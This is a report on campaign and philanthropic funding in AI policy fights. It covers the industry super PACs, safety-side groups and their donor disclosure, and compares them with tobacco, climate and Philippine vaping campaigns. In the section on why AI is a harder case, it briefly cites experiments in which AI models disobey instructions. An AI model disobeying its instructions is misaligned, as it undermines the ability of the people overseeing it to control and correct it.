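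Companies can seek a government's favor in ways that appear in neither kind of report. Nvidia and Apple each committed $25 million to President Trump's ballroom project, and Microsoft and Palantir gave $10 million each, according to The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chair over records*. Senator Richard Blumenthal has warned the technology donors that he may subpoena their records in January 2027. All four companies have a lot to gain from a friendly administration, though their gifts may have had nothing to do with AI rules.

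### What the results suggest

Bloomberg counted wins for 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a group can choose candidates who are going to win anyway. If a super PAC backed 40 certain winners and eight candidates with even chances, its candidates would win 44 of the 48 races on average even if its advertisements had no effect.

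*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election, and did badly in close races. American Mission spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republicans, in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost. In South Carolina, American Mission and a closely linked super PAC called Building the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

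The money may have made little difference to any of these defeats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a national swing that carried Democrats to victory in states they had seldom won. Data centres were also unpopular, and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. That unpopularity might have hurt a candidate known for taking AI money, but it might also have hurt any Republican who had supported building data centres.

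Bores's defeat in his primary is the network's best-known success, though a puzzling one. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025 because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act, but he was not among the favourites at the time. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, the attack helped his campaign. He finished second, although Public First spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry removed an opponent without gaining an obvious ally. The fight mobilised safety donors and cost the network the Brockmans' second $25 million.

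The network can't be sure that the winners it supports will agree with it. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulation after the network had paid for his advertisements. Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". The safety groups face the same uncertainty with the politicians they support.

The network's influence may show up in legislatures rather than in election results. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to scare legislators out of regulating AI. If that worked, some bills would never be introduced. A researcher could check whether legislators who saw the attack on Bores became less willing to sponsor AI bills than legislators with similar earlier records who hadn't seen it. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. The network's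 spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### The industry's defence

Leading the Future's super PACs list their donors, while its rival, Public First Action, has passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to the super PACs on its side. This comparison comes from Transformer, which Coefficient funds. Leading the Future's defenders can fairly say that it is more open in this respect. But voters can't see who gives to Build American AI, the part of its network that reporters have accused of the most deceptive practices.

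The super PACs name their donors, but their reports may also fail to show where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept, and no ruling on the complaint is known.

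The industry also says that its interest is legitimate. A company that has to follow dozens of different state laws has a real reason to want a single national one, and it has as much right to campaign for that law as a charity has to oppose it. Moffatt says that the network promotes policies that "protect workers, families, and communities." The network's commercial interest doesn't make that false. Most of its donors are well-known investors and executives, so listeners can take that interest into account, which they can't do when the message comes from an invented reporter.

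The industry presents its spending as an answer to well-funded opponents. David Sacks, who blames safety donors for AI's unpopularity, has launched an AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Safety donors had been paying for policy work for years before the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, existed, but the industry moved into elections first. Public First launched months after Leading the Future to oppose it, and a researcher who gave Public First's network $500,000 told Transformer that Leading the Future had motivated him.

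### "They do it too"

Safety groups make the same kind of argument when critics ask about their donors. The industry's spending is evidence against some of the accusations these groups face. It is hard to argue that a few philanthropists control AI policy in Washington when their opponents have larger lobbying budgets, easier access to the president and a super PAC network of similar size. Legislators who worry about rich donors should also hold Andreessen, whose conflict of interest is more direct, to the same standard as Moskovitz.

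Leading the Future's conduct isn't evidence that safety money comes from many people, that Public First Action's donors are public or that a funded expert is reliable. The industry side's use of an invented reporter also doesn't excuse anonymous donations on the safety side. Both sides have a 501(c)(4) with anonymous donors, and both have faced complaints that they bent the rules. In New York, an accountability group said that a super PAC called DREAM NYC had ties to Bores's campaign close enough to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

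The safety side has no known counterpart to the fake newsroom or the sham "doomer" account, so it would be wrong to treat the two sides' conduct as identical. Congress could address much of the shared problem by requiring 501(c)(4) groups to name the large donors behind their political ads. Public First Action would then have to reveal who supplied its $5.5 million, and Build American AI could prove that OpenAI had given it nothing.

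## How open are AI safety groups about their donors?

Some AI safety groups publish nearly everything about their donors, and others publish nothing. The most openly political groups tend to reveal the least. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, lists all the large gifts it receives, while Public First Action, which pays for election campaigns, won't discuss its donors.

| Group | Donors the public can name | Amounts | Where they appear | As of |
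|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Everyone who gave $70,000 or more | Yes, with the month | Its website | October 2026 |
| FLI | The Lightcone Foundation, its main donor in 2025 | Nearly all of about €38.5 million | German lobbying register | 2026 |
| Horizon | Good Ventures, and sponsors of donor-advised funds | Yes | Tax filings | 2022–2024 |
| METR | More than a dozen, plus "many others" | No | Its website | 2026 |
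| Encode | Seven organisations | No | Its website | August 2026 |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $40 million | Anthropic's announcements | July 2026 |
| Irreplaceable | None | None | Nowhere | September 2026 |

### Names without amounts

A donor's name alone doesn't show how much a group relies on that donor, who could be paying half the salaries or could have given $5,000 once. The British project *Who Funds You?* scores think tanks on whether they disclose their income, put financial details online, and name individual and corporate donors along with the amount each gave, according to Wikipedia. METR and Encode would both lose points for leaving out the amounts.

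Encode's *Donate* page names seven funders, including the SFF, FLI, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Archewell Foundation. A shorter version of the statement on the same page names only three funders "and others", and omits the SFF and FLI, the two that critics ask about most.

Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of the leading AI companies, but accepts gifts from those companies' "rank-and-file employees", which METR refuses. The difference matters because some of these employees are rich. Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of Molly White's tracker, shows that Peter Lofgren, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave $999,900 to one of Public First's super PACs. Encode's policy would allow a gift like that from an employee, but would bar even a small one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Encode also receives money through the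 SFF from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round. Its policy doesn't mention investors, so it can still truthfully say that it takes nothing from AI executives.

Naming only one donor can also mislead. Ji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, attacks ControlAI, a British group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, because its "only publicly named funder" is Tallinn. Ji has had to correct the headline's claim, since ControlAI wrote a British bill but only advised on the American one. If Ji is right about the funding, though, readers can't tell whether Tallinn pays for a tenth of ControlAI's work or all of it.

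Attacks on these groups have led to little new disclosure. OpenAI complained in October 2025 that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, but Encode's donor list is undated, so it's unclear whether the complaint had any effect. METR is not known to have published donation amounts since Kevin Bass accused it of depending on Anthropic's shares. FLI's German figures are public because German law requires it. In the clearest case of disclosure under pressure, Anthropic revealed an important condition on its gift to Public First Action only after a reporter asked about it.

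Disclosing donors also exposes groups to criticism. The Stanford Review used Encode's list of funders as evidence of a coordinated campaign, but readers could use the same list to check and correct what the newspaper said about the SFF and FLI.

### Public First Action's anonymous donors

When Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action in February 2026, reporters assumed the money would help candidates. One newspaper ran Bloomberg's report under the headline *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had forbidden that use. Anthropic disclosed the restriction after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law barring political contributions by government contractors. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had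 corrected the earlier reports, which made Public First Action look like a stronger opponent for Leading the Future than it was.

By the end of March, Public First Action had transferred about $5.5 million to its three super PACs. The dated transfers in White's tracker support this figure, adding up to $5.55 million. Transformer reasoned that, because of the restriction, none of this money could be Anthropic's, so at least $5.5 million must have come from other donors, whom the group had not named. Public First Action told Transformer that its policy is not to comment on donors.

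Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs, so his name is public. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) supports his claim, quoting a New York Times report that at least $26 million reached a cluster of Democratic super PACs through a nonprofit only a few weeks old. A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint about that nonprofit, so the practice may still carry legal risk.

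Transformer's figure is now far too low. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million more to its Democratic super PAC between April and June, bringing the total to roughly $15.5 million. On 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, and the other gifts in White's tracker, most of them from named people, come to about $4.3 million. If the group's total is right, some $55 million came from donors the public can't identify, though not all of that money was for elections. That is ten times what Transformer could show in April.

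The money can also pass through another committee. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Public First gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. A voter who looked up that super PAC's donors would find Public First, then have to find out who had funded Public First.

White's tracker describes the whole network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. That doesn't fit the super PACs, which can't use the company's gifts but can use its employees' money. The tracker lists about $3.2 million from employees, including $1 million from Amodei.

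### Does the restriction keep Anthropic's money out of elections?

The accounts keep a gift restricted to education separate from election spending, but one dollar can replace another. Suppose a 501(c)(4) has $30 million from other donors and spends half on public education and half on elections, which is roughly the legal limit for election spending. Anthropic then gives $20 million that the group may use only for education.

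| Spending | Before Anthropic's gift | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Education, paid for by other donors | $15 million | $5 million |
| Education, paid for by Anthropic | None | $20 million |
| Elections, paid for by other donors | $15 million | $25 million |

The group has obeyed the exact terms of the restriction, but Anthropic's gift still lets it spend $10 million more on elections, so half of the gift has in effect gone to elections. The gift frees other donors' money for elections and raises the legal limit on election spending, which depends on the group's total spending.

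Whether this happened at Public First Action depends on what the group would have done without Anthropic's money. By the end of June it had sent $15.5 million to super PACs, about a quarter of the $60 million it said it had raised elsewhere, so it had not needed Anthropic's money to stay within the limit. Its network spent much more in the autumn. The group could settle the question by publishing its budgets from before and after each gift.

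The restriction also depends on how education is distinguished from electioneering. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him. Because it didn't tell anyone how to vote, it doesn't necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, but it could still have won him votes. According to Birnbaum, the group announced advertisements supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, on the same day Anthropic announced its first gift.

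In April, Anthropic told Transformer that its money could not be used to influence federal elections. When it gave the second $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for "federal, state, or local office". The April statement may have been incomplete, or the terms may have changed. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing the gift agreements.

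Campaign finance reformers have given Anthropic little credit for the restriction. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists the company with Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen among donors who have together given over $180 million to the industry's super PACs and dark money groups.

### Irreplaceable and the student walkouts

Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August 2026 to organise student protests against AI, named no donors on its website, though the site mentioned an Education Fund and an Action Fund. In September, Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reported that the group was offering organisers $2,000 a week. Each would coordinate about a dozen large campuses, build political partnerships and run a programme for online creators. The group wanted walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October to demand a pause in AI development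 and public control of the technology.

Protos found that the Center for AI Safety employs Jeremy Ornstein, one of Irreplaceable's strategists. The founder of an AI safety fellowship had also described Irreplaceable as originating from the center. That's good evidence that the two are connected, but not that the center pays for the campaign. The article contains no reply from Irreplaceable, which is not known to have responded or named its donors since.

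The campaign may not have cost much. Covering 100 campuses would take about nine organisers, and paying them would cost $18,000 a week, or around $135,000 between the launch and the walkout on 20 October. One rich donor or several hundred small ones could easily have paid for that.

Organisers expected students at more than 50 campuses to take part, about half the original goal. Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* cited Irreplaceable as its source but did not describe the group or its funding. Students at Florida A&M University evidently had their own reasons to protest. WTXL reported that they organised with another group, Dream Defenders, and were most concerned about surveillance. One student also objected to employers using AI to reject job applicants.

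Some people have called Irreplaceable astroturfing. Its sponsor is hidden, which meets half of the definition, but the group advertised its paid jobs openly and did not pass its organisers off as volunteers. The accusation would be stronger if the students who joined didn't know that professionals were running the campaign, or if the Center for AI Safety had created it and kept that from them.

### Privacy and the charge of hypocrisy

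Donors to AI safety groups can have good reasons to stay anonymous. An OpenAI employee who gives to Encode is supporting a group that her employer has subpoenaed. A donor whose company depends on federal contracts might worry because administration officials have publicly attacked effective altruism. Courts have protected supporters' names for similar reasons. White's tracker lists one $85,000 super PAC donor, a trader, as "Redacted", although super PAC donors normally have to give their names.

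Conservatives make the same argument. DonorsTrust, which manages donor-advised funds for conservative and libertarian donors, offers anonymity to people who give to "sensitive or controversial issues", according to AllSides. Safety groups that want privacy for their own supporters should accept it for Build American AI's donors.

The case for donor privacy weakens as gifts get larger and closer to an election. Voters have more reason to know who paid for a $3 million advertising campaign than who gave $200 to a research group. Lofgren and Cohen gave large sums under their own names, so not every donor needs anonymity. But publicity can change what donors do. Brockman dropped a $25 million pledge to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested, which one could see as accountability or as punishment for his politics.

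Transformer found it ironic that Public First Action, which does not name its donors, lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair. Laws such as SB 53 make AI companies publish their safety protocols, not the names of their shareholders, so a group can support such a law and keep its donors private without contradicting itself. Transformer also accepted that secrecy about a dangerous AI system could do far more harm than a secret donation. But both kinds of transparency let outsiders check what a powerful organisation tells them. Public First Action has accused Leading the Future of hiding its real aims, and the accusation would be more convincing if Public First Action named its own donors.

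### What adequate disclosure would contain

A group should publish the name of every donor who gives $5,000 or more in a year, along with the amount and the month. Charities generally have to report such gifts to the IRS anyway. CarbonPlan, a climate research nonprofit, uses a lower threshold and lists every source above $1,000 on its *Funding* page. Epoch's threshold of $70,000 suits an organisation that receives tens of millions, but it would be useless for The Midas Project, which took in less than $75,000 in one year. Its founder, Johnston, has at least told potential donors publicly how much money the group had and how long it would last.

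The list should also give the purpose of each gift and any conditions. On its *Our finances* page, Open Contracting Partnership promises to disclose the source, amount and purpose of its funding, and it links to its audited accounts. If Public First Action had done this in February, people would not have spent two months thinking that Anthropic was paying for election advertisements.

When money arrives through an intermediary, the group should name the original donor if it can. Epoch AI has shown that this is practical. An earlier version of its *Our Funding* page lists $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025 and notes that the gift came from a donor-advised fund. Encode could explain whose money the SFF distributes, and any group could note which of its large donors own shares in AI companies.

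Donor lists should also include free services. CarbonPlan acknowledges free computing from Amazon and Microsoft, and METR's free use of AI models belongs on such a list too. Some organisations also promise that donors have no influence, as the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists does in *Our supporters*. Such a promise is worth making, but it can't replace the figures because outsiders can't check it. Groups should date every list and keep old versions online so that readers can see what changed after a controversy.

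Some donors will still need anonymity. A group can withhold their names and still publish how many there are, how much they gave in total and the size of the largest gift. It should then keep their money out of elections. Public First Action could do this by funding its super PACs only with money from donors who agree to be named.

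## What happened when tobacco, climate and health campaigns faced the same charge?

Opponents of the American anti-smoking and climate campaigns were largely right about who paid for them, but the harms those campaigns warned about were real. Critics had a stronger case in the Philippines, where anti-tobacco money helped pay for work on vaping rules, because the regulator had a conflict of interest and did not disclose it.

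### Tobacco: one foundation and its state coalitions

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity that sends fellows to Capitol Hill, began campaigning against smoking after Steve Schroeder became its president in 1990. It spent nearly $700 million on this work between 1991 and 2009, according to Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013). Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grantmaker, apparently studied the campaign as an example of how a foundation can change policy.

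The largest programme, SmokeLess States, cost $99 million and paid coalitions of health groups to press for higher cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws. RWJF helped to launch the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids in 1996 and gave it $50 million in 1999. *Tobacco Road Block* (2005), in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reported that this was still the foundation's largest grant to one organisation. Much of the anti-smoking movement therefore depended on one donor, as AI safety does now.

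American law forbids private foundations to earmark grants for lobbying. According to a summary of the programme that a pro-vaping campaigner posted on a web forum (Vocalek, in *The SmokeLess States Program*), the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (RWJF) got around this by encouraging its grantees to be activists, while the American Cancer Society and two similar charities supplied money for the lobbying it couldn't fund. A forum post is a weak source, but the arrangement would have been legal. Anthropic's restricted gift to Public First Action has the same problem as this arrangement, since a grant for education frees other money for politics.

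The tobacco companies' best-documented complaints concern ASSIST, a federal programme that supported tobacco-control coalitions in 17 states. The companies flooded state governments with requests for documents, accused staff of illegal lobbying and sued some of them. Their own files, made public through litigation, show that they deliberately attacked campaigners' funding. *Intimidation against advocates and researchers* (Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-part Philip Morris strategy: research the campaigners, befriend the moderate ones, reduce their funding and damage their credibility. According to *‘Public enemy no. 1’*, the company also hoped to tell AIDS charities how much state money went to tobacco control, so that the charities would compete for it.

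A complaint made for a bad reason can still be correct, and taxpayers had a fair interest in whether public money paid for lobbying. Evans-Reeves and her colleagues can't say how often such complaints were right. They searched for reports of intimidation, found 64 sources, and counted accusations of a conflict of interest as attempts to discredit people, so their study would find many attacks and few justified criticisms.

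One of those accusations resembles the one about Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. RWJF's fortune came from the drug and consumer goods company Johnson & Johnson, and some opponents of smoking bans said the foundation wanted to help the company sell nicotine patches. Drug companies did join the European alliance for smoke-free laws, where their own message was about helping smokers quit, according to *Tobacco Control and Health Advocacy in the European Union*. These companies were the bootleggers of Yandle's theory, and the laws they supported still protected people from smoke.

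### The National Smokers Alliance

The tobacco companies organised citizens of their own. According to a Philip Morris draft plan from July 1993, lobbying was getting harder and even representatives from tobacco states were becoming discouraged. The plan led to the National Smokers Alliance, a group Philip Morris financed that presented itself as a movement of ordinary smokers.

*Big tobacco's dirty tricks* explains that tobacco front groups usually hide or play down their ties to the industry and create the impression that independent people support it. Some of the anger they drew on was real, because many smokers did resent smoking bans. Build American AI's list of 500,000 supporters also reflects some real support, though the group at least put its own name on its advertisements.

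RWJF's coalitions also had a rich sponsor and paid staff, and, like the tobacco companies, they spent money to make their side look popular. But the foundation announced its grants, and well-known health charities led the campaign publicly under their own names, while the tobacco companies' campaign depended on people not knowing who paid for it.

### What became of the smoking laws and the science

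By the end of SmokeLess States, more than 30 states had raised cigarette taxes and six had banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco*, which adds that nobody knows what would have happened without the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (RWJF). *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011), an outside evaluation that RWJF commissioned, also found it impossible to determine how much credit the foundation deserved. Critics of AI safety funding should therefore be cautious about crediting a bill to a $3 million fellowship programme, since evaluators couldn't isolate the effect of $700 million after two decades.

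The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's money can't have created the scientific case against smoking, because the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, 27 years before the foundation began its campaign. Tobacco companies resisted the evidence for much longer. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* reports that Philip Morris conceded only in 1997 that smoking is addictive "under some definitions". A year later the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022) reports that in 2006 a federal court identified 145 acts of racketeering by tobacco companies.

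### Climate: the "Billionaire's Club"

On 30 July 2014 the Republican minority on a Senate committee published a 92-page report, *The Chain of Environmental Command*. Its subtitle said that a "club of billionaires and their foundations" controlled both the environmental movement and the Environmental Protection Agency. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2014) said the report exposed the most politically active donors and how far they went to hide their involvement. The White House memo about effective altruists makes much the same accusation.

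The report made three main charges. The first was that rich donors paid for politics through fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity accepts tax-deductible gifts for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Cause of Action, a conservative watchdog, complained that it had asked a Treasury inspector to investigate the practice almost two years earlier and that nothing had happened, so the practice's legality remained untested.

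The second charge was that a leading donor, the Sea Change Foundation, relied on a foreign company whose own donors were secret. The bookseller Blackwell's quotes this passage in its description of the report. This charge is the best of the three, because nobody could rebut it by pointing to a public list of grants.

The third was that activists and the EPA worked too closely together. In a follow-up, the House Oversight Committee noted that the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a large environmental group, had received $1,877,907 in EPA grants since January 2009. It also quoted a complaint that an "ideological and partisan group" had drafted a costly rule affecting electricity prices. The NRDC had published its own plan for limiting carbon emissions from power stations in 2012, so officials could have borrowed from it without secret dealings. Like the overlap between RAND's recommendations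 and Biden's executive order, the overlap between the plan and the rule suggests that the group had influence, but not that its donors dictated the rule.

Environmentalists hardly disputed the grants. Greenpeace accepted that the report tracked donations from foundations to groups such as the NRDC, but objected that it left out important context. DeSmog, a website that criticises opponents of climate policy, provided some of that context. It pointed out that David Vitter, the senior Republican on the committee, got more campaign money from oil and gas than from any other industry and owned shares in electric utilities. Those interests were a good reason to check his report carefully, but the grants had still been made.

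California Policy Center's *The Dead Billionaire’s Club That Runs the Environmental Movement* agreed with the report but disputed its name for the donors, since most of the money came from people who had died. This is an important difference from AI safety, where Moskovitz and Tallinn are alive and either could end a programme or double it next year.

### The money against climate policy

The best-known study of funding on the other side is the sociologist Robert Brulle's *Institutionalizing delay* (2014). It identified 91 American organisations that opposed action on climate change, with a combined income of just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Most of them also worked on many other subjects, so they spent far less than that on climate. Some news reports still presented the full figure as the yearly budget for climate denial, which is the same mistake as calling Coefficient's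 research grants a lobbying budget.

Brulle also found that by 2010 about a quarter of the foundation money he could trace to these groups came through DonorsTrust and a partner organisation, which conceal the original donors. Vitter's complaint about hidden money therefore applied at least as much to his own side.

The EPA completed its rule for power stations in 2015. The Supreme Court suspended it before it took effect and decided in 2022 that the agency had lacked the authority to make it. The environmentalists lost this fight although they were right about the science. The evidence that people are warming the planet comes from thermometers, satellites, ice cores and physics. Scientists in many countries collected it, mostly without money from the foundations in Vitter's report. Anyone who distrusts one research group can compare its temperature record with several others.

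### The Philippines: a regulator's undisclosed grant

Bloomberg Philanthropies, which distributes former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg's money, has supported campaigns against smoking in the Philippines and many other countries since 2007. In December 2016 the Philippine Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signed an agreement for up to $150,430 of this money. The International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease, known as The Union, managed the grant. The Philippine government expected to add $335,864, so the grant would cover 31% of the project.

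The FDA said it had applied for the grant because it couldn't afford enough staff. It spent most of the money on temporary workers, who studied how other countries regulated tobacco products. The FDA then used their research to write rules for electronic cigarettes and heated tobacco.

The grant became public in October 2020, during an online FDA consultation on those rules. Representative Estrellita Suansing asked whether the FDA had taken money from foreign organisations. According to Manila Bulletin's *Conflict of interest* (2020), an FDA officer said no, then revealed that a superior had told him not to answer. A more senior official later admitted that the FDA had received the money.

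Suansing and a colleague, Deogracias Savellano, called for an inquiry, and a committee of the Philippine House of Representatives held hearings in March and June 2021. One member called the grant "tantamount to bribery", according to Tobacco Asia's *Philippines Lawmakers Push Back Against Bloomberg*. Vera Files' *Emasculating FDA* reports that another called it an attack on the country's independence. Readers can check the main accusations one at a time against the committee's draft report.

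| Accusation | What the committee heard | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA concealed the grant | It admitted the grant only when legislators asked | Yes |
| An opponent of vaping paid people who worked on the rules | Grant-paid staff did the research; permanent staff wrote the final draft | Largely |
| The donors bought a policy chosen in advance | Savellano said they had recommended a ban; the FDA chose regulation | No good evidence |
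| New tobacco rules followed each grant | A legislator linked a 2014 order to a $192,000 grant; an FDA director said no outside money paid for that order | Disputed |
| Accepting the grant was illegal | A civil service official said it was lawful; the committee thought officials might be liable | Unresolved |

The criticism of foundation money was justified here, even if everything the temporary staff wrote was accurate. A regulator shouldn't ask one side of a dispute to pay for research on the rules that will decide it, and it certainly shouldn't tell a public consultation that it hasn't. The committee concluded that the FDA had failed to act judiciously and should have disclosed the grant when the consultation began.

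The evidence of a conflict of interest is also much stronger than what reporters found about the Horizon fellows in Washington. The records link named funders to a project, the project to hired staff, and the staff to a set of rules, but they don't include an instruction from the donor. Rolando Enrique Domingo, who headed the FDA, said the agency's application had not committed it to either a ban or regulation, and the FDA rejected the total ban that several anti-smoking groups wanted. Representative Rodante Marcoleta replied that the rules required such expensive studies that they could amount to a ban anyway.

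Some people later overstated the findings. Americans for Tax Reform, a US group that campaigns for lower taxes, wrote that the committee had outlined how the FDA and Bloomberg "colluded". The draft is harsh, but it doesn't go that far. It says that bias in the research cannot be ruled out and that FDA officials may be liable under two laws on the conduct of public officials. It adds that The Union and Bloomberg may also be liable, because nobody had produced a record of their registration as foreign agents. The draft also wrongly states that the FDA spent around 3.5 billion pesos of the grant on staffing, which is more than 400 times the entire grant at about 50 pesos to the dollar.

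The accusers had interests too. Savellano told the committee that his job was to protect the tobacco farmers in his region. The committee recommended banning grants from foreign private organisations that had not registered and disclosed them, but it also argued that the government should be able to accept donations from the tobacco industry, with some restrictions on contact. If grants from opponents of tobacco can bias a regulator, donations from tobacco companies can too.

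The inquiry coincided with a political shift towards the industry. In January 2022 doctors' groups asked President Rodrigo Duterte to veto what they called a "pro-industry" vaping bill, according to ABS-CBN News' *The controversial legislative journey of the vape bill*. The bill became law that July without a president's signature. It lowered the minimum age for buying vapes from 21 to 18 and gave most of the FDA's power over them to the trade department. The secret grant may have helped the bill's supporters by discrediting the FDA, though they already wanted lighter rules.

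The science on vaping is also less settled than it was on cigarettes. Most health authorities think vaping is less harmful than smoking, and those in Britain encourage smokers to switch, but the World Health Organization has favoured strict controls. An anti-smoking donor could therefore have been right about cigarettes and wrong about vapes. When experts disagree, it matters more who pays the people weighing the evidence.

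### Experiments on hidden and disclosed sponsors

In 2011, Charles Cho of ESSEC Business School and his colleagues tested whether astroturfing works (DeSmog, *The Science of Astroturfing*). They built fake websites about global warming, some imitating corporate front groups and others real grassroots organisations, and showed them to more than 200 undergraduates. Students who used the astroturf sites became more uncertain about the causes of global warming and humanity's part in it than students who used the grassroots sites.

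This shows that a front group's message can create doubt, at least briefly and among students. It is weaker evidence that hiding the sponsor matters, because the two kinds of site also made different arguments, and reading reasons to doubt something often increases doubt no matter who paid for the page. Showing people the same message with and without its sponsor's name would test the effect of disclosure better.

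In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent doctors summaries of imaginary drug trials. They made some trials more rigorous than others, and randomly varied whether each summary named the funder as a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or nobody. The 269 doctors who replied noticed the difference in rigour, but they also trusted a trial less when a drug company had paid for it, whether or not the trial was rigorous.

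Something similar might happen if every AI safety paper prominently displayed its donor's name. Readers would probably become more sceptical of all the papers, including those reporting careful experiments. They would also be more sceptical of an AI company's study showing that its product was safe. Readers can use disclosure to decide when to look more closely, but they still have to read the paper.

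### Why AI is a harder case

Safety groups sometimes answer critics by pointing out that tobacco companies also attacked the funding of people who turned out to be right. The comparison is fair as a warning about tactics. Whatever its reasons for demanding its critics' lists of funders, OpenAI used a method that Evans-Reeves and her colleagues describe.

The tobacco comparison doesn't help to show that AI might kill everyone. Before the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (RWJF) began funding anti-tobacco work, researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and non-smokers for years and counted how many died. Nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has not happened. The nearest equivalents are incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face and experiments in which models disobey instructions. Experts who have seen this evidence disagree widely about what it implies for future systems.

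The forecasts may be right even though they are unproven. The case against cigarettes was also incomplete in 1950, and smokers who waited for certainty would have kept smoking for another decade or more. But a legislator who wants to discount the donors' influence has less evidence to check with AI than with tobacco or climate, because she can't ignore the funded advocates and look at death rates.

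Advocates prefer the examples of tobacco and climate to a less flattering one, the campaign against population growth, which the Ford Foundation and John D. Rockefeller III supported for decades. It too rested on forecasts of catastrophe. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Harvests grew much faster than he expected, and famine killed far fewer. In one year of that decade, India sterilised more than six million people, many under pressure from officials. The Indian government was responsible for that coercion, but American foundations had spent years helping to persuade governments that population growth was an emergency.

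## Is it legitimate for billionaires to finance technology policy?

The Ford Foundation and John D. Rockefeller III promoted population control largely in the open, and probably believed they were preventing famine. Critics who still object to their role must think that rich donors can have too much power even when they are honest and mean well. Three political theorists have developed that objection in detail, though none of them would ban large gifts. Their arguments count most against donors who take over the government's work or attach conditions to money that officials need. Only some AI safety philanthropy comes close to doing either.

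### Three objections to generous donors

In *Just Giving*, Rob Reich of Stanford University argues that big philanthropy often turns private wealth into public influence, and that this power is largely unaccountable, often permanent and "lavishly tax-advantaged". Voters can't remove a foundation's trustees, and a foundation has no customers to lose. An American in the top tax bracket who gives $1 million to a charity can save up to about $350,000 in federal income tax, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost of a cause they had no say in choosing. Reich would keep foundations, but he thinks American foundations have to justify their legal privileges by doing something for democracy that governments and companies don't.

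Gifts to a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC aren't deductible, so the tax part of this objection counts against a grant for laboratory AI safety research but not against election spending, which most people would find more troubling. One of Reich's critics argues in Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* that rich individuals are a bigger problem than foundations because they don't have to disclose their spending and face fewer limits on lobbying. If Congress made foundations less attractive, Moskovitz could pay his grantees directly, and the public would lose the tax return that lists every grant.

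Emma Saunders-Hastings, who wrote *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, starts from the idea that citizens should share control over whatever affects them in common. She told Wisehart (2022), in *Emma Saunders-Hastings*, that a donor can undermine this shared control while doing real good. The Gates Foundation, for example, offered to help states apply for federal education money if they showed they shared its priorities for schools. The officials wanted the money for education, and nobody was corrupt in the ordinary sense, but a rich donor's preferences still shaped public policy. She objects to conditional offers like this one and to gifts that replace decisions voters should control.

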